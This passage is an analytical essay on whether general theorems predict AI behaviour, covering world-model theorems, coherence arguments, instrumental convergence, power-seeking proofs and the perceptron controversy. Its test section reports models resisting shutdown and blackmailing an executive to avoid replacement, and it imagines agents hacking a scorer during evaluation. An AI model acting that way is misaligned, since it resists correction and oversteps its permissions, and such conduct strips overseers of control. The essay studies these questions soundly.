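A newly started AIXI or NARS also fails the condition, because it has not yet learned anything about the one particular environment in which it must do nearly as well as possible from its first move. The theorem therefore concerns what an agent has learned by the time it is competent. It can cover such different designs because how the agent learned doesn't matter.

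The environment can also violate the theorem's assumptions. A robot that falls off a roof can't return to the top and try again, so its world contains states with no way back. Nothing in the real world returns to exactly the same state fifty times. Richens and colleagues expect an agent to need at least as much knowledge in realistic environments, but their theorem doesn't prove this.

Two papers from 2026 removed some of the other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent that chooses between the two options by tossing a coin always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, so at a δ of one half it could pass without knowing anything.

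Cifuentes also found a simpler set of goals that is enough for agents that don't randomise. If an optimal agent would rather bet on seven failures in a row than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than on eight failures in a row, the probability of success must lie between about 0.188 and 0.203. Each of these goals offers only two sequences, whereas the original goals combine every order in which the successes and failures could occur.

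*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent do well on every test goal with a requirement that it do well on average. In a bet where one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that loses no more than 3% of the best possible success rate can pick the worse option at most 4% of the time. If the chances are 51% and 49%, it can pick the worse option more than three-quarters of the time and stay within the same limit. We can therefore infer what an agent knows from its good performance only where a mistake would greatly reduce its chance of success.

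Nayebi also proved that an agent that can't see everything needs memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end of one is locked. An agent betting on whether the door will open must remember how it got there. More generally, if two histories call for different bets and the difference matters enough, a successful agent's memory must distinguish them.

Even then, success doesn't require complete knowledge of cause and effect. Suppose half of patients recover if they take a drug, and half recover if they don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half. An agent can know both recovery rates, and choose perfectly between treating and not treating, without knowing which is true. Nayebi showed that even perfect performance on the test goals doesn't settle what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment.

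### Does the agent use the model?

A lookup table that lists the best action for every goal and every history meets the theorem's condition. Anyone could therefore use the questions about red and green lights to learn from the table that the door opens 30% of the time. But the table doesn't simulate the door or plan anything. It contains the model only in the sense that someone could work out the model from its entries.

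Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim to have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

The difference matters for predicting how a system will respond to a change. A robot that plans with a model can change its route for every goal that involves the door when it learns that the door is locked. Correcting one entry in a table changes the system's behavior in only one situation. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these systems, so it doesn't guarantee that a capable agent will adapt as a planner would.

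Cifuentes also pointed out that after the first move in the test goals, an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it will eventually reach the door and push it. This makes the result less impressive. Only the first move takes any thought, and that move is a bet about a probability, so the theorem largely derives knowledge of probabilities from the ability to answer questions about them. Cifuentes added that the result might fail if the agent also had to reach its goals quickly.

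A similar caveat applies when the agent can't see its surroundings. Cifuentes proved that an optimal agent must know the true transition probabilities even in a world where every state looks the same. That result depends on goals that refer to the true states, which the agent can achieve without ever finding out that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. More generally, Nayebi states that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals don't depend on.

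The theorem still shows that a system that can carry out a very wide range of instructions must have obtained detailed information about its environment, whatever its design. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. Richens and colleagues reply that training an agent without an explicit model doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning one. They are right about agents that meet their condition, though developers may still find it easier to let training determine where that information is stored.

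They also hope people will extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. Their small environment already has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An environment with a hundred on–off switches has about 10^30 states, which makes it impossible to check every combination, so they call for procedures that scale better.

### An older theorem with a similar conclusion

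The idea that control requires a model goes back at least to Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning roughly that the two have matching structures. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, and people still debate whether it proves the claim in its title.

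Richens and colleagues read Conant and Ashby's paper as proving that, under several strong assumptions, the regulator must respond to each state of the system in one definite way. Conant and Ashby call this set of responses a model. But the best and simplest regulator for keeping a darkroom dark in any weather is a shutter that stays closed. It responds to sun, rain and snow in one definite way, so it counts as a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

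Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) offers a repair in which the regulator must store a summary of the information it receives before it learns which of many tasks it must do. If the tasks vary enough, the smallest summary that allows the best performance must distinguish any two pieces of information that support different beliefs about the system. A shutter has only one task, so the repaired theorem doesn't imply that it models the weather. Richens and colleagues similarly avoid the problem by requiring success at many different goals. In both results, the agent must have a model because its tasks vary, and even great skill at a single task may not require one.

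Artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks without any apparent model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model of its environment. This theorem covers more systems than that of Richens and colleagues, but it establishes less about them, because the fact that an observer can describe a system in some way is weak evidence about how the system works. The same problem affects the best-known argument that capable systems must have goals.

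### Does avoiding losses mean having goals?

Suppose a train passenger prefers the window seat to the aisle, the aisle to the middle, and the middle to the window, and will pay £1 for each improvement. Starting at the window, she pays to move to the middle, then to the aisle, then back to the window. She is now in her original seat and £3 poorer, so she would certainly have been better off staying put.

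*Coherence arguments* generalise from such cases. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how much they value each outcome. Related arguments show that an agent that violates such conditions will follow a *dominated* strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Many people in AI safety inferred that an advanced AI would pursue some goal consistently, because it would presumably avoid sure losses. Arguments that such systems would seek power often start from this conclusion.

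Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Whatever a system did, its behaviour maximises the function that assigns 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other. The passenger who moved in a circle is coherent if she values moving seats and paying for it. So "acts as if maximising expected utility" doesn't rule out any behaviour, and a system can satisfy it without having what anyone would normally call a goal.

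The objection is logically correct. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The disagreement is mostly about which further assumptions are justified.

One option is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If the passenger cares only about where she ends up sitting and how much money she has left, and prefers more money to less, then no utility function fits her behaviour, so coherence rules it out. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about what she cares about. Anyone applying the argument to AI would need a reason to think that an AI will care about final outcomes rather than its own actions along the way.

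Another option is to count only simple utility functions. A function that fits a million random movements has to list them all, so it is no shorter than a record of what happened. "Win at chess" is short, but it accounts for a chess program's moves in countless positions. Simplicity is therefore a reasonable test for whether a system has a goal, but that doesn't show that every capable system will pass it. The measure of simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the functions, just as AIXI's depended on the choice of reference machine.

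Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion, since a force may not prevail. An agent that already cares about some outcomes, and can notice that it is losing them because of its inconsistencies, has a reason to become more consistent. This seems right for a system that can examine and change itself. How far it changes depends on how much it loses by being inconsistent and what else it cares about, and a theorem about dominated strategies doesn't determine either of these.

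Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* notes the same gap in coherence theorems, which show that a better strategy exists but don't directly address whether anything will select it. A shop can lose a little money on every umbrella it sells, for years, if its owner never checks the figures and no competitor opens nearby. Similarly, training can leave an AI with inconsistent preferences if the inconsistencies rarely affect its score.

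Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with results of this kind. One can attribute beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, but that doesn't show that it has learned anything about the world. Their theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in its actual environment, which an agent acting at random generally would not. A claim that every capable system must have some property is informative only if some systems lack that property, and every system maximises some utility function or other.

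### What learning requires

According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no method does better than any other across all problems. LeCun and his co-authors use the theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence. It also seems to make talk of "every capable system" pointless, because it is hard to see what could be capable in general.

Suppose there are three inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of the first two inputs and has to predict the third. If it sees 0 and 0, the only labellings left are 000 and 001, and either prediction is right for one of them and wrong for the other. The same is true whatever the first two labels are. If all eight labellings are equally likely, every learner, however capable, is right half the time on average.

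The result depends on the labellings being equally likely. Suppose instead that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six have 1/12 each. When the first two labels match, a learner should now predict the same label again, which will be right 75% of the time, because 000 is three times as likely as 001, and 111 is three times as likely as 110. When the first two labels differ, it can still only guess. The first two labels match two-thirds of the time, so its overall accuracy is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 67%. A learner that always predicts a change after two matching labels, and guesses otherwise, is right about 33% of the time.

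Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are far from equally likely in this sense. Fewer than one in a thousand long strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs to produce more of them. Yet Chinchilla and the PNG format both shrank ordinary images considerably. If images were drawn uniformly at random, we would not expect to see one that compressed so well.

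Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks have an *inductive bias* that suits this structure. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. In the example, the inductive bias is what makes the learner predict 0 after seeing 0 and 0.

The No Free Lunch theorem implies that a learner of any design must have a bias that suits the problems it faces if it is to do better than chance. In the example, both remaining labellings are equally consistent with the two labels the learner has seen, so the data can't favour one over the other. AIXI's bias is its universal prior, a neural network's comes from its architecture and training method, and an animal's comes partly from evolution. The theorem doesn't imply that these biases must be the same or be represented in the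 same way.

It also helps with the dispute over whether human intelligence is general. According to The Decoder, LeCun and his co-authors argue that even under ideal conditions the human brain covers only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said that similar arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". If each possible problem counts equally, LeCun's side is right, but nearly all of those problems are noise that no system could learn to predict. Hassabis's claim is about the much smaller set of problems with enough structure to be learned, and the No Free Lunch theorem gives no reason to think that human abilities cover only a small part of that set.

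## Will AI systems of different designs pursue the same intermediate goals?

Knowing that a capable system has a world model isn't enough to predict what it will do with that model. The best-known general claim about AI is an attempt to predict behaviour, based on the observation that very different goals often share the same means. Someone who wants to open a restaurant and someone who wants to make a film both need money first. If AI systems are similar in this way, people could predict some of what an AI will do without knowing its design or final goals.

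*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first AGI conference, whose editors included Wang and Goertzel.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk about the paper, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. Improving its own algorithms would help it play better, so it has a reason to modify itself. But a modification that slightly changed its goals would make all its later behaviour bad by its present standards, so it also has a reason to work out exactly what its goals are and protect them. The coherence arguments in the previous section give it a reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. It will resist being switched off, because it could then no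 longer play chess. And since space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, it will try to get more of them, even at other people's expense.

Omohundro said he didn't care whether a system was built from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He expected almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those discussed at the conference, to converge on one architecture through learning and self-improvement. His theory therefore describes one class, agents that consistently maximise a utility function, and he predicted that other systems would turn themselves into such agents. Wang expected nearly the opposite, since he thought an AGI's goals would keep changing with its experience.

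Chess programs play far better than any human, but they don't resist being switched off, because they only choose between chess moves and the positions they evaluate don't include an off switch. Omohundro's argument doesn't cover them, because he defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal. "Any design" therefore means any design that can reason about the wider world, including itself, and act on it. That class is still very large, but a system can have superhuman skill without belonging to it.

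### Bostrom's two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) split the subject into two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is the existence claim discussed earlier, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

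The instrumental convergence thesis has two parts. The first is that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. The second, which Bostrom presented as an implication of the first, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these intermediate goals. He discussed five such goals and gave exceptions to each.

| Intermediate goal | Why it helps | When it may not help |
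|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can keep working towards its final goal | The agent is software and can rely on exact copies of itself |
| Keeping the same final goals | Its future self will work towards them too | Others will cooperate only if it changes its goals, or part of a goal costs too much to store |
| Becoming more intelligent | It will make better decisions | It can get reliable advice, or the improvement costs more than it is worth |
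| Better technology | It can do more with the same materials | It has no use for the technology, or development costs too much |
| More resources | Nearly every physical project needs matter and energy | It lacks a cheap way to get them, or rivals already hold them |

Some of the exceptions are ordinary. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. It needs less intelligence once it no longer has to move around.

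But Bostrom thought that even an agent with a modest goal could seek unlimited resources. An agent that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recount them. Each recount would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as nothing else it could do had a higher expected value.

### From "useful" to "likely"

Goertzel accepted that some means are useful for a wide range of goals, but in his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser he denied that many agents would therefore pursue them. He thought this inference assumed a process like natural selection, whereas people might engineer AIs carefully. Animals that don't look for food die out, so we can expect wild animals to look for food. No such process guarantees that a machine will have a trait its makers deliberately left out.

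He also thought that "a wide range" was too weak to support the inference. Umbrellas are useful in a wide range of cities, but that doesn't mean most people outdoors right now are carrying one. If Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals and situations, Goertzel would have been more willing to accept the inference but would have rejected the premise.

Goertzel argued against orthogonality with an *interdependency thesis*, according to which intelligence and final goals are "in practice highly and subtly interdependent". If so, some goals would be much more common than others at a given level of intelligence. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence caring only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. Goertzel objected that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. He expected that an AI with such a goal would probably end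 up with a less idiotic one once it was connected to the real world, but he had no evidence for that either.

Muehlhauser had a good answer to the word "idiotic". In the first part of their dialogue, he and Goertzel had both defined intelligence as a kind of skill at achieving goals, whatever those goals are. By those definitions, a goal can't be unintelligent in itself. But this doesn't refute the interdependency thesis, because things that are defined separately can still be correlated, as height and weight are.

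Muehlhauser replied to the objection about natural selection that intelligent systems make plans instead of following fixed rules. A planner that would do better with more computing power can work this out without having evolved to want it. If its makers added a rule against acquiring computing power without changing its final goal, a superhuman planner would look for a way around the rule.

This reply shows that the thesis doesn't depend on natural selection, but it narrows the claim to planners. Goertzel doubted that people would find it useful to describe a superhuman mind as optimising anything. A planner also weighs drawbacks, so it will pursue a useful means only when that means is worth more than the alternatives. Before we can say that a planner is likely to pursue a useful means, we need to know how often that is the case.

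### A proof for simple worlds

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of how often optimal behaviour involves seeking power. It defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to a single end state, such as being switched off, where it stays forever. Going right lets it choose any of three other end states. Each end state has its own reward, and an optimal agent goes to the one with the highest. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

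Their measure of the power an agent has in state *s* is:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

V* is the most reward the agent can expect to collect if it starts from *s*, with each later reward counting γ times as much as the one before. R(s) is the reward for starting in *s*, which the agent can't affect, so the formula subtracts it. 𝔼 is an average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the end state on the left has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. So the agent has more power if it goes right, and going right is usually best.

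The theorem doesn't require random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The largest reward is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in the other 18. Whatever rewards we start with, most rearrangements of them favour going right. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour seeking power.

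Turner and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that its behaviour is exactly optimal. One set of options must also contain a copy of the other, as a set of three end states contains a copy of a set with only one. Their broadest result covers agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. Being switched off is usually a single state with no way out, while staying on leads to many others, so such agents would tend to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

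Even for optimal agents there are exceptions. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

The main difficulty is that the theorem gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others. If designers always put the highest reward on the left, the agent will never go right. The theorem would still be true, because most of the possible rearrangements would favour going right. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suggest that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how well engineers can specify rewards, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

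The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the agent can choose which of five rooms to be switched off in, and the rewards can differ between rooms. Going left now leads to five end states and going right to three, so if rewards are random, going right is optimal in only three cases out of eight. A description of the world that distinguishes many ways of being off can reverse the majority, much as the choice of programming language could reverse a majority among programs.

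### Agents that are not optimal

No real AI behaves optimally in a complicated environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition called *retargetability*. Roughly, a decision-maker is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

Their example is a version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible outcomes. Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose he goes for whichever outcome has the highest value. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he will choose to die. If death swaps values with the cherry, he will go for the cherry, and if it swaps with the apple, he will go for the apple. Each assignment of values that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to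 survival. Of the six possible assignments, two lead to death and four to survival.

The rule doesn't have to be sensible for the theorem to apply. Turner and Tadepalli also consider a rule that involves no planning or values. It has a dial numbered from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies at 1 and survives at the other five settings. But the theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always sends him into the ghost, because that rule is not retargetable.

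Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. An older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room of the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards can't get it to go anywhere else. An algorithm that explores further can find both the key inside the first room and a sword outside it. It learns to stay if the key is worth more and to leave if the sword is worth more. People want training methods that can teach an agent to do many different things, which is close to wanting retargetable ones. Turner and Tadepalli therefore predict that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most reward settings. They call part of this argument speculative because it assumes that different rewards give an agent different internal goals.

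The conclusion also depends on what the settings control. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the settings reward the first move itself, four of the five moves they could favour are fatal, so most settings lead to death. If they reward where the player ends up later, most settings favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more places. Turner and Tadepalli think that a system that people can retarget only by rewarding particular actions is less worrying, but also less useful. If they are right, demand for useful AI will push developers towards the more worrying kind. The case for applying the result to the systems people will build rests more on this economic argument than on the theorem.

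### Is the pursuit worth the cost?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money and might fail.

Bostrom's paper contains the beginnings of a reply. A superintelligence with mature technology might need to build and launch only one self-copying space probe to start collecting resources from a large part of the universe. When resources are that easy to get, even a small benefit makes them worth collecting. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. An AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as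 possible will not stop to develop advanced technology, because that would delay the milk. Bostrom's paperclip-counting agent would develop it, because no other use of its time would serve its goal better. Both examples are consistent, so we can't use either to determine which kind of goal is more common.

Gallow then grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what it would probably choose. He finds that it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more options later.

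These biases can be small. Suppose an agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, and the values of all four outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell curve. The coin toss is the best option about 30% of the time, and each certain outcome about 35%. The coin toss is best less often because its value is an average of two values, which makes it less likely to be extreme.

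The bias towards having more choices later is the one Turner and colleagues found at the fork. Gallow points out that it differs from a bias towards survival, resources or power in the ordinary sense, though they may coincide in particular decisions. He found no bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources in general, and concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's fear of a catastrophe weakly at best.

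Even the bias towards preserving desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. A woman who gives up her goal of running a marathon isn't irrational when she stops training, because she no longer has the goal. It is harder to say whether she was irrational to give it up while she still had it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin) argues that Bostrom also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and considers whether it could mean making the goal more likely to be achieved. On that reading, an action can promote a goal by making it only slightly more likely, which is a poor reason to predict that an agent will take that action.

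The philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to the leading power-seeking theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). He extends the criticism to other defences of instrumental convergence in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). He argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in the strong form that the case for existential risk requires, in which AIs seek so much power that they disempower humanity. Any theory of instrumental convergence should predict that a delivery robot will recharge its battery, because the robot is acquiring a resource that serves its goal. But recharging is harmless, and a theory that predicts it may not predict harmful behaviour.

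The critics are right that no theorem has established the strong form. But their calculations don't show that it is false of the systems people will build, because developers don't pick an agent's desires at random or shuffle its rewards. Companies want agents that complete long and difficult tasks, and an agent with such a task probably has more reason to stay switched on than one with a random desire. Companies can also train their agents to accept being switched off, and how these pressures balance is an empirical question.

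### Tests on current models

In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown so that it could carry on in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow itself to be shut down.

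Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the experiment that year in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They pointed out that the instructions conflicted, since the model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the interference disappeared. They concluded that the models had interfered because it was unclear which instruction took priority, and that the experiment was not evidence of a drive to survive.

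Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), makes this explanation look incomplete. Several newer models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to, in some conditions up to 97% of the time. Clearer instructions affected the rate, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda would expect, but so did wording that evoked self-preservation. That wording shouldn't matter if the models were only trying to work out which instruction had priority.

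Instrumental convergence doesn't require a separate goal of survival. A model that avoids shutdown only to finish its maths problems is behaving as Omohundro said the chess robot would. The re-analysis is evidence against a drive that persists whatever people tell the model, but it fits Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that people can counteract. It also shows that one clear sentence was enough to counteract the drive in those tests, whereas Omohundro expected a powerful system to treat such barriers as problems to solve.

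*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model managing email at a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it, along with a secret it could use against him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures don't estimate how often a model would do this in ordinary use. In a version where Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and about 7% of those where it stated that the situation was a test.

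Models from different companies behaved strikingly alike, but all of them are large language models trained on much of the same human writing, which includes many people who fight for their jobs and many fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. The behaviour may have come from reasoning that replacement would stop the models from achieving their goals, or from continuing a familiar kind of story. Only the first explanation gives a reason to expect the same behaviour from a design that never learned from human text, such as NARS.

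A clearer test of Muehlhauser's argument about planners would involve behaviour that no familiar story suggests. An example would be agents that, during an evaluation, broke into an outside computer to find out how the scoring program worked, although nobody had asked them to.

Information about the scorer helps an agent score highly on almost any scored task, so a planner could work out for itself that the information was worth having. Bostrom also expected agents to value many kinds of information as a means to their goals. But if agents broke in to get information about the scorer, that would not be evidence that they wanted to survive or accumulate resources. If the agents were hundreds of copies of one model, they would not count as hundreds of independent tests. Agents of a design trained without scores might have no interest in scorers at all.

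## What happened when earlier researchers generalised from one class?

Anyone who applies the results of those tests to all AI is generalising from one class of designs. Researchers in physics and AI have generalised this way before. Some of their conclusions held up and others failed, including one based on theorems that are still correct.

### Perceptrons

A *perceptron* is a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. Its basic part is a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's learning rule adjusts the weights after each mistake and always finds correct weights if any exist.

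For some tasks, none exist. The simplest is *exclusive-or*, in which the unit must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ, they have to satisfy four conditions:

| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

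Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can find values that satisfy all the conditions.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of MIT, proved much broader results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They allowed a perceptron to have detectors that each compute anything from part of a picture, and a threshold unit that weighs the detectors' outputs. One of their theorems is about parity, which here means whether the number of black dots in the picture is odd. (Exclusive-or is parity for two dots.) They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one detector takes input from every position in the picture.

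To see why, suppose the picture has n positions and no detector looks at more than k of them. Rearranging the dots doesn't change the parity, so we can average the weighted total over all rearrangements, and the average will still be on the correct side of the threshold. This average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of black dots. As that number goes from 0 to n, the correct answer alternates, so the average has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n. In a 20 by 20 picture, at least one detector has to look at all 400 positions, which is enough to compute the parity without the other detectors.

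They also studied connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. One example has three long parallel lines, with a short stroke at each end joining the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece only if the two ends differ, which is exclusive-or again. If every detector is too narrow to cover both ends, the weighted total splits into a part for each end, and four conditions much like those in the table cannot all hold. Detectors that can cover scattered positions do better, but Minsky and Papert proved that the number of positions they need grows without limit as pictures get larger.

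These claims concern the limits of networks with one layer of adjustable weights. A network with a second layer can compute exclusive-or. One unit can fire when at least one input is on, another when both are on, and an output unit when the first fires without the second. Specialists knew this in the 1960s, but they had no good way to train such a network. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) calls multilayer training a "reverse salient", a part of a technology that lags behind and holds back the rest.

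Minsky and Papert saw no reason to think that the attractive features of perceptrons would carry over to multilayer networks, and their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension would be "sterile". They said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem.

That distinction soon disappeared. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) describes an official history in which Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this reading came from the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that was establishing its legitimacy and its own ways of allocating money and authority. Specialists, however, interpreted the same results in several ways. According to Triple Ampersand (2020), Olazaran and the sociologist Trevor Pinch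 call these two ways of describing a controversy the "official-history mode" and the "research-area mode".

The book's effect on funding is harder to judge. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an online textbook chapter, reports that Olazaran quoted a US Navy research official on how much less money the Navy gave Rosenblatt than the defence agency ARPA gave symbolic AI. If so, the imbalance did not begin with the book. The book probably made the imbalance easier to defend, because funders could now cite a proof, even though it didn't support their decision.

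In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train multilayer networks. The output of a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect and doesn't reveal which direction would reduce the error. Rumelhart and his colleagues instead used units whose output changes smoothly. A small change to any weight then slightly changes the final error, and backpropagation uses calculus to compute that effect, working back from the output layer by layer. Networks trained this way learned exclusive-or and parity. Others had discovered the method earlier, but it had received little attention.

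One working example was enough to refute the claim that nobody could usefully train multilayer networks, but the theorems about single-layer networks are still true. According to Olazaran, people rewrote the official history after neural network research revived.

Papert (1988) complained that the standard history had cast him in a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. He admitted that there was some hostility behind *Perceptrons*, and that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were wasting money and effort, but said their main concerns were more fundamental. In an expanded edition that year, they argued that the new networks had succeeded only on small problems and might not cope with larger ones. This was a fair objection at the time, and no theorem about single-layer networks could have settled it. Answering it took much larger networks and far more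 data.

### Symbol systems

Symbolic AI also produced a general claim. Newell and Simon (1975) proposed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that a *physical symbol system* has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system combines physical patterns, called symbols, into expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and delete those expressions. An expression can designate an object, meaning that the system can use the expression to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. General-purpose computers come very close to meeting this definition.

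Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. They used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence would turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. The "necessary" half is therefore a claim about what every possible design requires. They called the hypothesis "an empirical generalization and not a theorem", and said they knew of no way to demonstrate it by logic alone.

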